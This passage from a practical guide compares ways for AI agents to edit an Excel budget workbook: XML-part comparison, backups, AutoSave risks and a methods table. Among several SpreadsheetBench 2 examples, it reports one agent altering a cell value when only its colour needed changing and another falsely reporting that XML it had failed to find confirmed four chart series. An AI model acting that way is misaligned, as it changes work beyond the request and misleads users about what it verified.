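- A formula can become a constant, which is why step 2 also lists the contents of cells.

Direct XML editing allows a much stricter comparison. After the change to C7, every part except `sheet1.xml` and `workbook.xml` should be identical to the original, so even an altered chart colour would show up. The comparison doesn't work after a save in Excel or openpyxl, because both rewrite parts the user never asked to change.

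The cell comparison can also reveal mistakes unrelated to saving. In another *SpreadsheetBench 2* task, an agent had to correct font colours in a financial model. It changed the value of cell C90 from -0.3 to 0.3, when the cell only needed a different colour. A list of changed values would have shown this error, though no library or file format would have prevented it.

Letting the script decide whether the file passes is safer than leaving that decision to the agent. In a third task, an agent searched a workbook's XML for its new chart, got no matches, and then reported that the XML confirmed all four data series.

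Once the new file passes, someone can rename it to `budget.xlsm` and keep the old one as a backup. Other workbooks may link to the budget by its file name, so they could keep reading the old figures if the new version stays named `budget-edited.xlsm`. With an assistant inside Excel, the user should make the copy before giving the first instruction, because AutoSave may save the assistant's changes over the original before the user can copy it.

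### Choosing a method

| Method | Where it works | Main cost | What it keeps | Typical ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-application editing | Where the user has a supported version of Excel | Subscriptions, and little scope for automation | Features that the installed version of Excel supports | Formulas replaced by values; unwanted edits saved to the original |
| Direct XML editing | Any system that can read ZIP files | Programming and testing for each kind of edit | Every part that the script copies | Old formula results; invalid XML; references that no longer match |
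| Part-preserving library | Depends on the library | Testing it on realistic workbooks first | Unread parts, and sometimes unread content in edited sheets | Incomplete support inside the edited sheet; old formula results |

If the agent has to work without Excel, direct XML editing is the best way to change C7. The edit moves no cells and needs no new features, and the strict comparison can show that nothing else changed. If the user already has the workbook open, an assistant inside Excel is easier and recalculates the totals immediately.

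Inserting a new budget line, however, is worth leaving until someone can open the workbook in Excel. Excel adjusts the formulas, drop-downs and chart ranges itself, while a script would have to find and correct each of them.

If only openpyxl is available, the agent should make the inventory before it edits anything. Openpyxl is usually fine for a workbook with only values, formulas and ordinary formatting, as long as something recalculates the formulas afterwards. For `budget.xlsm`, the agent should tell the user that saving would remove the drop-down and ask whether to continue.
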